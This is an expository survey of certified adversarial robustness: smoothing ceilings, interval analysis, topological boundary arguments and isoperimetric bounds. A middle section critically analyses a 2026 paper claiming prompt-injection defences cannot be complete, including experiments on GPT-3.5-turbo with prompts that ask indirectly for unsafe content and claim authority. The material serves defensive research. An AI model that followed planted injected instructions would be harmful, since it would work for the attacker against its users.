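The two figures for the largest-entry limit may not be records. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls Lipschitz-based methods the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, so the best result there is probably above 35.3%.

Larger networks seem to achieve higher certified accuracy. In tests on 400 ImageNet categories, Hu and colleagues raised a 32-layer network's certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 22.9% to 30.0% by making it four times as wide. Increasing the depth from 32 to 128 layers raised certified accuracy only from 26.2% to 26.8%.

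The radii are small, however. At a Euclidean limit of 36/255, an attacker who changes each entry's brightness by one step (1/255) can alter at most 36² = 1,296 entries, less than 1% of the 150,528 in an ImageNet picture of the usual size.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only one set of perturbations, and an attacker may use a perturbation outside it. A Euclidean certificate of radius 1.0 on ImageNet does not cover a rotated photograph, or a sticker on a road sign, if the change in pixel values is longer than 1.0. Nor does it cover changing each of an image's 150,528 entries by a single step of brightness. Nobody would notice that change, but its Euclidean length is about 1.5.

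Some inputs have no certificate. At the smaller ImageNet radius, LipNeXt fails to certify a correct label for 58.8% of test images. It mislabels 43% even without an attack. The other 16% or so get the right label but no certificate, and some of these may still be robust, because a Lipschitz bound can overestimate how much a perturbation changes the output. Exact verification would show which ones are robust, but it takes too long on large networks. A certificate also doesn't prove that the label is correct, since a classifier can give the same wrong label throughout a neighbourhood. Certified accuracy counts only correct labels, but someone using the classifier on a new image has no true label to compare with.

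A certificate still works when the attacker has already altered the image and the defender never sees the original. If the classifier gives the same label to every image within distance $R$ of the altered one, and the attacker moved the image by less than $R$, then the original is inside that region and gets the same label. The defender can therefore certify whatever image arrives and know that no alteration smaller than $R$ changed the label.

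Finally, the proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Goodfellow notes that every function on a digital computer is either constant or changes in jumps, and a function that jumps has no Lipschitz constant in the strict sense. Software can also have bugs. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) therefore presents a certifier with a machine-checked proof of correctness, and marks other systems' record figures as "unverified".

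### Ceilings on smoothing

Some theorems limit what certificates can achieve, but each applies to only one method of proof. The best known concern smoothing against an attacker who may change every entry of the input a little.

A Euclidean certificate of radius $R$ implies a largest-entry certificate of $R/\sqrt d$, because changing all $d$ entries by $r$ moves the input a Euclidean distance of $r\sqrt d$. For an ImageNet picture, $\sqrt d$ is about 388, so the radius of 1.163 from the earlier example becomes 0.003, less than one step of brightness. To certify the common benchmark of 8/255 with the same label probabilities, Gaussian smoothing would need a noise level of about 5.2 on pixels that run from 0 to 1. Cohen and colleagues used at most 1.0 for the ImageNet results they highlight, and at that level accuracy on unaltered images had already fallen to 44%.

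Would a different kind of noise do better? Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, show that it cannot do much better if the noise is independent from entry to entry. Their proof uses a classifier that only looks at the sum of all the entries. The noise gives this sum a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt d$, because independent noise partly cancels out. An attacker who raises every entry by $r$ raises the sum by $rd$, with no cancellation. The attack therefore wins once $r$ is somewhat larger than $\sigma/\sqrt d$. The exact theorem is

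$$r_\infty\le\frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{2d}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p_A}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{p_B}}\right)$$

whenever $p_A$ is at least one half. For the ImageNet example this gives 0.009, about three times what Gaussian noise achieves.

Noise spread evenly over a cube does much worse, even though the attacker's perturbation set is also a cube. If each entry receives uniform noise between $-b$ and $b$, Kumar and colleagues prove that the largest-entry radius is below $2b/d$. Shifting a high-dimensional cube slightly along every axis leaves very little overlap with the original, so the noise does almost nothing to hide the shift. With the same variance as before, the radius on ImageNet is at most about 0.003 of one step of brightness.

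Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, drop the assumption of independence. They argue that noise protecting every possible classifier must look almost the same after any shift the attacker can make. The attacker's cube has long diagonals in many directions at right angles to one another, so the noise must be wide in all of those directions. For a fixed largest-entry radius, the noise variance in nearly every pixel must therefore grow in proportion to the number of pixels. They conclude that the noise will eventually dominate the useful information in the image.

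With the constants in their proof, certifying 8/255 on an ImageNet picture at the label probabilities used above requires an average noise level of only about 0.06, far less than people already use. The theorem of Kumar and colleagues requires about 1.7 for independent noise and 5.2 for Gaussian noise. At this size, the more general theorem rules out almost nothing, but the requirement for Gaussian noise is a serious obstacle.

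Whether heavy noise destroys the useful information also depends on the task. Suppose the rule that picks the brighter side of a picture is now applied to one with 150,528 entries, whose left half is brighter by 0.1 on average. Noise of 5.2 in each entry would make the picture unrecognisable, but it nearly cancels out over so many entries, and the rule is still right more than 99.9% of the time. Gaussian smoothing then certifies a largest-entry radius of 0.05, or almost 13 steps of brightness. If the noise level grows with $\sqrt d$, this radius stays the same in any dimension.

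That example also affects how to read the strongest of the three results. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) consider every smoothing scheme that uses only the probabilities of the labels, even if the noise changes from one input to the next. They state that in high dimensions no such scheme can certify non-trivial accuracy beyond a largest-entry radius on the order of $1/\sqrt d$. The brighter-side rule does so using only label probabilities, so the statement cannot hold for every data set and must be about schemes that have to work for data in general. Applying the limit to photographs is a further claim, though it may well be true, because telling one breed of dog from another depends on finer detail than comparing two halves of a picture.

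These ceilings don't limit the other methods. The brighter-side rule is linear, so the formula for linear classifiers certifies the same radius of 0.05 without noise. The ceilings also don't limit smoothing for every measure of distance. Against an attacker with a limit on the sum of all changes, Yang and colleagues used uniform noise to certify 39% of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 4.0, up from a previous best of 14%.

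Later research has tried to reduce the dimension in which the noise acts. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) smooths in two lower-dimensional spaces and combines the results into a certificate for the full image. The certificate is for Euclidean distance, so it does not remove the ceiling for largest-entry changes. A Lipschitz network designed for the largest-entry distance avoids that ceiling more directly.

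### A ceiling on interval analysis

Interval analysis computes a lower and upper bound for each value inside a network that hold under every allowed change to the image. If the lower bound on the right label's score is above the upper bound on every other label's score, the image has a certificate. The method is fast and never certifies anything false, but it ignores how values depend on each other. Suppose two units both copy an input that lies between 0 and 1, and the output is the first minus the second plus 0.5. The output is always 0.5, but interval analysis treats the two units as unrelated and reports a range from −0.5 to 1.5, so it cannot prove that the output is positive.

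Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. For any network that classifies just three points, there is a true statement about its behaviour around those points that interval analysis cannot prove. The statement may differ between networks, and interval analysis may still prove many others.

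Their second theorem is stronger but covers only networks with one hidden layer. For any radius below 1, they construct a set of points, each 2 away from the next, that no such network can classify with an interval certificate at that radius. A robust classifier for these points does exist, because the regions around them do not overlap. The theorem does not cover deeper networks, and neither theorem covers more precise verification methods.

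Training can make the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack very small. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* lists a CIFAR-10 network whose training used interval analysis directly. At a limit of 8/255, its certified accuracy is 35.3% and its accuracy under attack is 35.4%, so almost every image it classified correctly under attack also has a proof. This training lowers accuracy on unaltered images, which the network classifies correctly only 48.9% of the time. Newer training methods are designed to recover some of that accuracy. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* both train a network to imitate a second one that has learned to withstand attacks but has no certificates.

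## The boundary argument and what it assumes

Each certificate described so far covers one input and its surroundings. A short proof shows that a classifier that uses two labels cannot have a certificate at every input if the inputs form a connected space.

A space is connected if it can't be divided into two non-empty parts so that every point has a little room around it inside its own part. The numbers from 0 to 1 are connected. Cutting them at 0.5, for example, fails because 0.5 has no room on one side, whichever part it is in. The set of all images whose pixels can have any brightness from 0 to 1 is also connected.

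The inputs can be split into two sets, those labeled "cat" and all the others. Neither set is empty, because the classifier uses "cat" and at least one other label. If every input had a positive robust radius, each would be surrounded, out to that radius, only by inputs from its own set. A connected space cannot be split this way, so at least one input has a robust radius of zero.

Fading a photograph labeled "cat" into one labeled "dog" produces such an input, because the label must change at some point along the way. The blend where it first changes has a radius of zero, since "cat" and some other label both occur arbitrarily close to it.

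Researchers treat this fact as common knowledge that needs no proof, which is harmless here. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) introduces it with the word "clearly" and gives no proof. Izza and Marques-Silva's result about global robustness is the same fact.

### Digital images

A digital image can't change smoothly, because each entry usually has only 256 levels of brightness. The nearest different image is one step, or 1/255, away. Every classifier therefore has a trivial guarantee at every digital image against changes smaller than one step, because no such changes exist.

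No classifier that uses at least two labels can do better than that at every image. Any ImageNet picture can be turned into any other by changing one entry by 1/255 at a time, in at most 255 × 150,528 steps, or about 38 million. If the classifier gives the two pictures different labels, at least one step must change the label. The images just before and after that step differ by 1/255 in a single entry.

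Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, use a similar picture. They treat images as the points of a graph and join two images if they differ in exactly one entry. Any class that does not fill the whole graph must then contain an image with a neighbour outside the class. (They go on to prove something much stronger about most images in a class, using an isoperimetric theorem.)

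The pair of images this walk finds may not interest anyone. If the changes run from the top row to the bottom, nearly every image along the way has the top of one photograph and the bottom of the other.

### Four assumptions

The argument needs four assumptions, and a guarantee becomes possible if any one of them fails. Suppose inputs are numbers from 0 to 1, and the classifier returns "high" for inputs of 0.5 or more and "low" for the rest.

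- The inputs form one connected piece. If inputs can only lie between 0 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 1, even after an attack, every input has a radius of at least 0.2.
- Every input gets a label. A classifier that gives no answer near 0.5 can keep "low" and "high" apart.
- The classifier uses at least two labels. One that always returns "low" has an infinite radius everywhere.
- The guarantee must hold at all inputs, including ones that never occur. If the original inputs lie in the two separate ranges but the attacker may move them anywhere from 0 to 1, each still has a radius of at least 0.1.

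For a guarantee of fixed size, a gap between inputs helps only if it is wider than the change the attacker may make. Brightness levels in digital images are 1/255 apart, so the argument fails for them only when the attacker's change must be smaller than one brightness step.

People most often want to drop the last assumption. Suppose that in a finite set of photographs, any two with different labels are more than $2\epsilon$ apart, and that a classifier gives each new image the label of the nearest photograph. Changing any of these photographs by up to $\epsilon$ then doesn't change the label the classifier gives it, because the changed photograph is still closer to its original than to any photograph with another label. The classifier still has inputs with radius zero, but they lie between the photographs.

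The argument makes no use of mistakes, so even a perfect classifier has inputs of radius zero.

### How many inputs are affected

With the threshold at 0.5 and all inputs from 0 to 1 equally likely, a change of up to 0.01 can alter the label only for inputs between 0.49 and 0.51. That is 2% of inputs, so the other 98% keep their label within a radius of 0.01. Within a radius of 0.001, 99.8% do.

A different classifier on the same inputs could be far more vulnerable. If the label alternates at 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on up to 0.99, no input is more than 0.01 from a change of label, and an attacker who can move inputs slightly further than that succeeds on every input. The connectedness argument applies equally to both classifiers, so we cannot use it to determine whether the vulnerable share is close to zero or close to one. Proving that most inputs are vulnerable requires an isoperimetric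 theorem or a similarly strong result.

### Abstaining near the boundary

Leino and colleagues change the definition of global robustness so that a useful classifier can meet it. They add an output, written ⊥, that means "no answer". A classifier is then $\epsilon$-globally robust if no two inputs within $\epsilon$ of each other receive different answers, where ⊥ does not count as an answer.

In the example with one threshold, the classifier could abstain on inputs less than 0.01 from 0.5. Any "low" input is then at least 0.02 from any "high" input, so an attacker must move an input by at least 0.02 to turn one answer into the other, but 2% of inputs get no answer.

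For a network, ⊥ needs a score of its own. Let $y_i$ be the score of label $i$, let $K_i$ be an upper limit on that score's Lipschitz constant, and let $j$ be the label with the highest score. Leino and colleagues set

$$y_\perp=\max_{i\neq j}\{\,y_i+(K_i+K_j)\epsilon\,\}.$$

The network abstains unless $y_j$ is larger than the score of ⊥. This is the earlier certificate for several labels, where $K_i+K_j$ limits how fast the gap between two scores can close. With the earlier scores of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 1 for "fox", and every constant equal to 2, the score of ⊥ at $\epsilon=0.4$ is 3 + 4 × 0.4 = 4.6, so the network outputs "cat". At $\epsilon=0.6$ the score of ⊥ is 5.4, so the network abstains.

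An answer therefore comes with a certificate for $\epsilon$, so any two inputs with different answers are more than $2\epsilon$ apart. Otherwise, their midpoint would lie within $\epsilon$ of both, and the two certificates would give it different labels.

A network that abstains on every input also meets the definition, so it matters how many correct answers abstention withholds. On CIFAR-10, with a Euclidean limit of 36/255, the network that Leino and colleagues trained labelled 77.0% of test images correctly when it had to answer and 58.4% when it could abstain. Abstention therefore withheld a correct label from 18.6% of images, though it may also have withheld some wrong ones. An ordinary network labelled 85.7% correctly but could certify none of them. The gap between accuracy with and without abstention has since narrowed. It is 11 percentage points at the same limit for LipNeXt, the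 2026 network in the earlier table.

The connectedness argument still applies if we treat ⊥ as a third label, so a tiny change can always move some inputs from an answer to no answer. That may be enough for an attacker. A mail filter can pass a doubtful message to a person, but a car's braking system can't wait for one. Abstention can also help when there is no limit on how test inputs differ from the training data, but that requires a different argument.

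### The Defense Trilemma

A recent claim about prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a language model will read, such as a web page, uses the same topology. The blog post *The Prompt Injection Impossibility* (June 2026) opens by presenting two papers as formal proofs that prompt injection in AI agents "cannot be fully solved". The theorems in one of them, *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026), are about a much narrower question.

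The boundary argument concerns a defence $D$ that rewrites each prompt before the model reads it. A score $f$ measures how far the model's behaviour on a prompt departs from what its designers want. Prompts that score below a threshold $\tau$ are safe and those above it are unsafe. The defence is "utility-preserving" if it leaves every safe prompt unchanged, and "complete" if every rewritten prompt scores strictly below $\tau$. The theorem is that no continuous defence is both utility-preserving and complete if $f$ is continuous and the prompts form a connected space that contains both safe and unsafe ones.

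To see why, suppose that a prompt is a number from 0 to 1, which is also its score, and that the threshold is 0.5. The defence leaves every number below 0.5 unchanged. Because it is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, and 0.5 is not strictly below the threshold. In general, connectedness ensures that there is some prompt $z$ at the threshold with safe prompts arbitrarily close to it. The defence leaves those safe prompts unchanged, so by continuity it must leave $z$ unchanged too. Bhatt and colleagues call this boundary fixation.

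The failure may be very small. For example, a defence could replace every prompt $x$ above 0.5 with $1-x$, so that a prompt scoring 0.9 becomes one scoring 0.1. This folding defence is continuous, leaves safe prompts unchanged, and makes every other prompt safe except the one that scores exactly 0.5. Bhatt and colleagues accept that the theorem is "true but harmless" if behaviour at the threshold is benign, and advise designers to set the threshold where this holds.

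They also claim that the impossibility survives if the defence may change the scores of safe prompts by up to $\epsilon$. But their theorem for that case shows only that some prompt at the threshold ends up with a score of at least $\tau-\epsilon$, which can be safe. In the example, a defence that caps every score at 0.45 is continuous and complete, and it changes safe scores by at most 0.05. Any positive tolerance is enough to avoid the trilemma there.

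### From one prompt to a region

The next result assumes Lipschitz constants $L$ for the score and $K$ for the defence. Since the defence leaves $z$ in place, it cannot move nearby prompts far from $z$, and so

$$f(D(x))\ge\tau-LK\,\mathrm{dist}(x,z).$$

A prompt close to $z$ therefore ends up at most slightly below the threshold. Bhatt and colleagues add that the band of prompts scoring between $\tau-\epsilon$ and $\tau$ has positive volume. Every prompt in this band is either already safe or exactly at the threshold, so the result is less serious than it sounds.

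Only the theorem about a persistent unsafe region concerns prompts that stay above the threshold, and it needs an extra condition. Let $\ell$ be the largest change in score per unit of distance that the defence produces when it moves a prompt. The defence moves $x$ by at most $(K+1)\,\mathrm{dist}(x,z)$, so it lowers the score by at most $\ell$ times that. A prompt stays unsafe if

$$f(x)>\tau+\ell(K+1)\,\mathrm{dist}(x,z).$$

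If one prompt meets this condition, so does everything close enough to it, which gives a region of positive volume.

Whether any prompt meets the condition depends on the defence. The score has to rise away from $z$ more than $K+1$ times as fast as it changes along the defence's moves. If the defence moves prompts in the direction where the score changes fastest, $\ell$ equals $L$ and no prompt can meet the condition, as Bhatt and colleagues point out. In the folding defence, for example, both of the constants are 1, so a prompt would have to score above 0.5 plus twice its distance from 0.5, but it scores only 0.5 plus that distance.

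Bhatt and colleagues estimate that Llama-3-8B, a small open language model, meets the theorem's condition for a hypothetical defence that replaces each prompt with the nearest safe one. This cannot be right if the defence is continuous, because the theorem would then imply that a whole region stays above the threshold, and the defence by construction leaves nothing there.

Their experiments have a similar weakness. They scored GPT-3.5-turbo on prompts arranged in a grid by how indirectly each asked for unsafe content and how much authority it claimed. Of the 82 grid cells they filled, 66 were unsafe. The theorem correctly predicted all 66 for a defence that does nothing, but an unsafe prompt that nobody changes is bound to stay unsafe. A second defence moved cells almost exactly along lines of equal score. The theorem predicted that three cells would stay unsafe, and they did, along with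 65 others. Bhatt and colleagues also tried defences that jump to a safer cell within a fixed number of grid steps:

| Longest jump allowed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe cells left | 66 | 55 | 47 | 29 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

These jumps are not continuous, so the theorem does not restrict them. The zeros show how much the theorem depends on continuity, but they are not evidence that a working defence exists, because moving a cell on a grid is much easier than rewriting a real prompt.

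The paper lists other mechanisms that its theorems do not cover: training the model to behave safely, changing its architecture, filtering its outputs, combining several defences, adjusting the threshold, human review, and any system that may reject a prompt. It also excludes blocklists and yes-or-no classifiers. This is hard to reconcile with its introduction, which includes input classifiers that flag suspicious prompts among the defences it addresses. A filter that replaces every flagged prompt with a harmless one is discontinuous, and the paper's counterexample shows that such a defence can be both utility-preserving and complete.

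The boundary argument extends to long conversations and random rewriting under similar continuity assumptions. The version for a chain of software tools also requires the whole chain to return every safe prompt unchanged, which few useful chains would do.

### Continuity and connectedness in text

Real prompts are finite strings of characters. If we measure distance by the number of edits, any two different prompts are at least one edit apart, so no prompt has others arbitrarily close to it. Every defence is then continuous, but the space of prompts is totally disconnected, so the theorem's assumptions don't hold for literal text. Its conclusion doesn't hold either, because a defence that replaces every prompt at or above the threshold with one fixed safe prompt is continuous, utility-preserving and complete.

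Bhatt and colleagues give several replies on the project's website. In *Formal Framework* they argue that continuity only means treating nearly identical prompts in nearly the same way. Their example is a tokenizer, the program that splits text into numbered pieces, which they say "varies continuously on edits of the input". But the pieces are discrete, and a one-letter edit can change how a word splits. They also mention classifiers with a continuous score, but a filter that acts when the score passes a threshold still changes abruptly at that threshold.

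Continuity is a more plausible assumption inside the model, which turns each piece of text into a list of numbers. A defence that adjusts those numbers smoothly could meet the theorem's assumptions. However, only some lists correspond to text, and if the boundary point is not one of them, an attacker who can only type cannot submit it.

*Continuous Relaxation (Tietze Bridge)* gives a more mathematical reply. If finitely many prompts in a connected space have been scored, the Tietze extension theorem gives a continuous score on the whole space that matches them. When the scored prompts include both safe and unsafe ones, any such continuous score has a boundary point that the defence must leave unchanged. The paper concludes that the impossibility is a property of the data.

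The example in *From Discrete to Continuous* shows the difficulty. Four prompts score 0.12, 0.30, 0.76 and 0.95, and the threshold is 0.50. If we place them on a line by score, the folding defence leaves the first two alone and turns the others into points scoring 0.24 and 0.05, so all four are now safe. The unavoidable failure is at 0.50, a point that the interpolation added and that corresponds to no prompt.

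Bhatt and colleagues also prove a result for finite sets that uses no topology. A defence that leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every output safe must give two different prompts the same output. If the defence turns an attack $u$ into a safe prompt $v$, it also leaves $v$ unchanged, so both become $v$. *Discrete Impossibility* concludes from this that software that logs or detects attacks has to examine the prompt before the defence rewrites it. The finite result does not show that any attack gets through, because the defence is meant to give an attack the same output as a harmless prompt.

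The summary in the project's code repository, *Geometric Limits of Defense Design*, extends the impossibility claim to "discrete token spaces" and to any mechanism that prevents the set of unchanged prompts from being exactly the safe set. The second extension is circular. If a defence leaves every safe prompt unchanged and the unchanged set is not exactly the safe set, then some prompt that is not safe must also be unchanged.

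### What the check in Lean establishes

Bhatt and colleagues wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. They report about 360 theorems in 46 files, with no use of "sorry", the command that lets an author skip a proof. This is good evidence that the formal conclusions follow from the formal assumptions, but it is no evidence that prompts satisfy those assumptions or that a score exactly at the threshold is harmful.

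Lecture notes from MIT (2026) recommend formal checking especially for long and fragile proofs. The proof of boundary fixation has five short steps that a mathematician can check by hand, so Lean adds little to our confidence in it. The doubtful parts are the prose interpretations of the theorems, which Lean does not check.

A reader should therefore compare each formal statement with the sentence that describes it. *Continuous Relaxation (Tietze Bridge)* claims the impossibility for every continuous extension of the data, but the Lean theorem printed on the same page states only that one such extension exists. The stronger claim follows from the main theorem. The paper also has a "defense dilemma" about how strongly a defence should act, but its Lean version is a statement about two positive numbers and does not mention defences.

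Bhatt and colleagues wrongly remark that the prompts scoring exactly $\tau$ have zero volume whenever the score is Lipschitz, a claim they note they did not formalize. A Lipschitz score can equal $\tau$ over a whole region. For instance, if $\tau = 0.5$, the score can be 0.5 for all inputs between 0.5 and 0.6. The paper's main theorems do not depend on this remark.

Lean can also accept a false result if a proof relies on more than Lean's core. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a case from this September. One of Lean's functions for cutting up strings should have returned an empty string according to its logical definition, but the compiled version returned a non-empty one. A proof that trusted the compiled code could derive a contradiction, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. The core program that checks proofs was not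 at fault, and printing the axioms behind the "theorem" showed the extra assumption that the compiled code was correct.

The problem affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, including version 4.28.0, which Bhatt and colleagues used. According to *Lean Dependency Graph*, their proofs rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, which would rule out this loophole. Anyone can check this by rebuilding the files and printing the axioms.

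## From one vulnerable input to most inputs: the isoperimetric theorems

The boundary argument doesn't establish whether an attacker can succeed on 2% of inputs or on nearly all of them. That depends on how fast sets of inputs grow as nearby inputs are added. For any set $A$, let $A_r$ be $A$ together with every input within distance $r$ of it. If $A$ is the error region, $A_r$ is the set of inputs that an attacker with limit $r$ can turn into errors, so the probability of $A_r$ is the adversarial risk.

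That probability depends on the shape of $A$, and nobody knows the shape of a large network's error region. An isoperimetric inequality identifies the set that grows most slowly among all sets with the same probability as $A$. Whatever its shape, $A$ grows at least as fast as that set.

In one dimension, the share of inputs on which the attacker succeeds grows slowly with the size of the allowed change. Suppose inputs are numbers from 0 to 1, all equally likely, and the model misclassifies only those below 0.01. To succeed on half of the inputs, the attacker needs a change of 0.49, which is more than the average distance of 1/3 between two random inputs. In thousands of dimensions, the attacker needs only a small fraction of the average distance.

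### The Gaussian case

Suppose an input has $d$ entries, each an independent normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a set $A$ has probability $p$, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality is

$$\Pr[A_r]\;\ge\;\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)+r\big),$$

where distance is Euclidean and $\Phi$ is the normal probability used for randomized smoothing. The two sides are equal if $A$ is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. The number of dimensions does not appear.

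For example, a classifier might err whenever the first entry is above 2.33, which happens for 1% of inputs. An input whose first entry is $x_1$ is then $2.33-x_1$ away from an error. Half of all inputs have a first entry above 0, so a change of 2.33 is enough for half of them. The inequality guarantees that no other error region of the same probability does better:

| Attacker's limit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.33 | 3 | 4 | 4.65 |
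|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible adversarial risk | 1% | 9% | 37% | 50% | 75% | 95% | 99% |

Error regions of other shapes are easier for an attacker to reach. Suppose the classifier errs on the longest 1% of inputs. If inputs have 3,072 entries, as CIFAR-10 images do, this means it errs on those longer than about 57.1. The median length is 55.4, so the attacker can cause errors on half of the inputs by stretching each by less than 1.7.

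A change of 2.33 is small compared with the length of a typical input and the distance between two inputs. The squared length of an input is a sum of 3,072 squares that average 1 each, so a typical length is about $\sqrt{3072}\approx 55$, and two random inputs are about 78 apart. The attacker therefore needs a change only about 4% as long as the input. For an ImageNet picture, which has 150,528 entries, the typical length is 388, but the attacker still needs a change of only 2.33, or 0.6% of that length.

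A random change of the same size spreads over all 3,072 entries and moves the first one by only about 0.04, so the error rate rises from 1% to about 1.01%.

Lowering the error rate helps, but slowly. Doubling the distance at which half of the inputs are at risk, from 2.33 to 4.65, requires cutting the error rate from one in a hundred to about one in 600,000.

### Classifiers that already make mistakes

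Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, applied this reasoning to a made-up data set. Its inputs lie on two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the label is the sphere an input lies on. If a classifier mislabels a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere in $n$ dimensions, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of the order of

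$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n}.$$

The slowest-growing error region is a cap, the part of the sphere cut off by a plane. For an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, the formula gives 0.10.

Gilmer and colleagues call their proof a sketch. They take the result about caps from an older theorem and replace the exact area of a cap with a normal approximation, which they checked by sampling a million points. The formula works well for small error rates but can't be exact at an error rate of one half, where it gives a distance of zero even though most points outside a half-sphere are some distance from it.

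They also trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions. It made no mistakes on 20 million random test points, but an attack that moved points along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. For an error rate of one in ten million, the formula allows an average distance of at most about 0.23, so the network was not far below the limit.

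The theorem does not limit a classifier that makes no errors. A rule that checks whether an input's length exceeds 1.15 labels both spheres perfectly and gives every input a robust radius of 0.15, in any number of dimensions. Gilmer and colleagues found that a simpler network, which adds up squares, learned a perfect rule with unlimited training data. When trained on only a million examples, it had an estimated error rate below one in ten billion, but adversarial examples still existed. They conclude that the only way to become much more robust on this data set is to make fewer ordinary errors, not that robustness is impossible.

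The same geometry also places most errors close to correctly labelled inputs. In the Gaussian example, a random error is on average only 0.34 beyond the boundary. Gilmer and colleagues infer that adversarial examples have no identifying feature for a detector to find. I don't think this quite follows, because attackers don't choose errors at random. An attacker who always makes the smallest possible change would produce inputs whose first entry is almost exactly 2.33, and a detector could check for that value.

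*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* proves the corresponding theorem for the random yes-or-no forms described earlier, where distance is the number of boxes changed. On a form with 10,000 boxes, the number of ticks averages 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50. The forms with the most ticks make up one of the slowest-growing error regions, and the top 1% of forms have more than about 5,116 ticks. A typical form is therefore about 117 box changes away from an error.

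With $n$ boxes and an error rate of 1%, an attacker can reach half of the forms by changing about $1.17\sqrt n$ boxes, and 99% of them by changing about $2.34\sqrt n$. These figures are limits for large $n$, but direct calculation gives nearly the same values for 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 boxes. The bounds proved for every $n$ are $1.52\sqrt n$ and $3.04\sqrt n$.

### One proof for many distributions

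Spheres, Gaussians and strings of bits each have their own isoperimetric inequality. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, show that a cruder property, concentration, is enough. Let $\alpha(b)$ be the largest probability that can remain outside a set of probability at least one half after the set expands by a distance $b$. For the Gaussian, $\alpha(b)=1-\Phi(b)$. A distribution is concentrated if $\alpha(b)$ is tiny even when $b$ is small compared with the size of a typical input.

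The theorem is that if a classifier's error rate is above $\alpha(b)$, an attacker with limit $b$ can succeed on more than half of all inputs. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the attacker can succeed on at most half of the inputs. The safe inputs, which are all farther than $b$ from any error, then have probability at least one half.
2. Growing the safe set by $b$ leaves out a probability of at most $\alpha(b)$. The errors have a higher probability than that, so the grown set must contain at least one error.
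3. That error is within $b$ of a safe input, which contradicts the definition of "safe".

The inputs the attacker can reach now have a total probability of more than one half, so allowing a further change of $b_2$ leaves inputs with a total probability of at most $\alpha(b_2)$ out of reach.

Mahloujifar and colleagues apply this to normal Lévy families, sequences of distributions in which

$$\alpha_n(b)\le k_1e^{-k_2b^2n}$$

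for two constants $k_1$ and $k_2$, where $n$ is the dimension and distances are usually scaled so that a typical input has length about 1. An attacker facing any fixed error rate then needs a change of order $1/\sqrt n$. The sphere, the Gaussian and the cube all belong to such families. So does any distribution with independent entries, if distance is the share of entries changed.

One formula in the paper understates the change an attacker may need. To go from an error rate of $\varepsilon$ to an adversarial risk of $1-\gamma$, the proof adds two distances, one containing $\sqrt{\ln(k_1/\varepsilon)}$ and the other $\sqrt{\ln(k_1/\gamma)}$. The printed theorem instead takes the square root of the sum of the two logarithms, which is smaller. In the Gaussian example, a change of 3.96 is enough to raise the risk from 1% to 99% according to the printed formula, but the half-space requires 4.65.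 Adding the two distances gives a valid bound of 5.59. The error does not affect the $1/\sqrt n$ rate.

The method also covers attacks on the training data, because a training set of $m$ independent examples is a single random input with $m$ entries. Suppose 1% of training sets of 10,000 examples lead to a classifier with a particular fault. The inequality for independent entries then implies that an attacker who sees the training set can produce that fault 99% of the time by replacing about 304 examples with other correctly labelled ones.

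Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of adversarial robustness*, uses a different condition, called a transport inequality. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of inputs in one class. The inequality requires that, for every other distribution $\nu$,

$$W_2(\nu,\mu)\le\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\mu)}.$$

Here $W_2$ is the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability must move to turn $\mu$ into $\nu$. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two distributions are. The parameter $\sigma$ acts as the noise level of the class. If $\nu$ is $\mu$ restricted to a set of probability $p$, the divergence is $\ln(1/p)$.

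Suppose the classifier mislabels a share $p$ of the class, and a share $q$ is farther than $\varepsilon$ from any input with a wrong label. Moving probability from the first group to the second takes a distance of at least $\varepsilon$. Going by way of the whole class takes at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/p)}+\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/q)}$. The second quantity can't be smaller than the first, so, writing $\varepsilon_0=\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/p)}$,

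$$q\le \exp\!\Big(-\frac{(\varepsilon-\varepsilon_0)^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)\quad\text{for }\varepsilon\ge\varepsilon_0 .$$

With $\sigma=1$ and an error rate of 1%, $\varepsilon_0$ is 3.03, and at most 1% of the class stays correctly classified under every change of size up to 6.07. The exact Gaussian figure is 4.65, so the more general method gives a looser bound.

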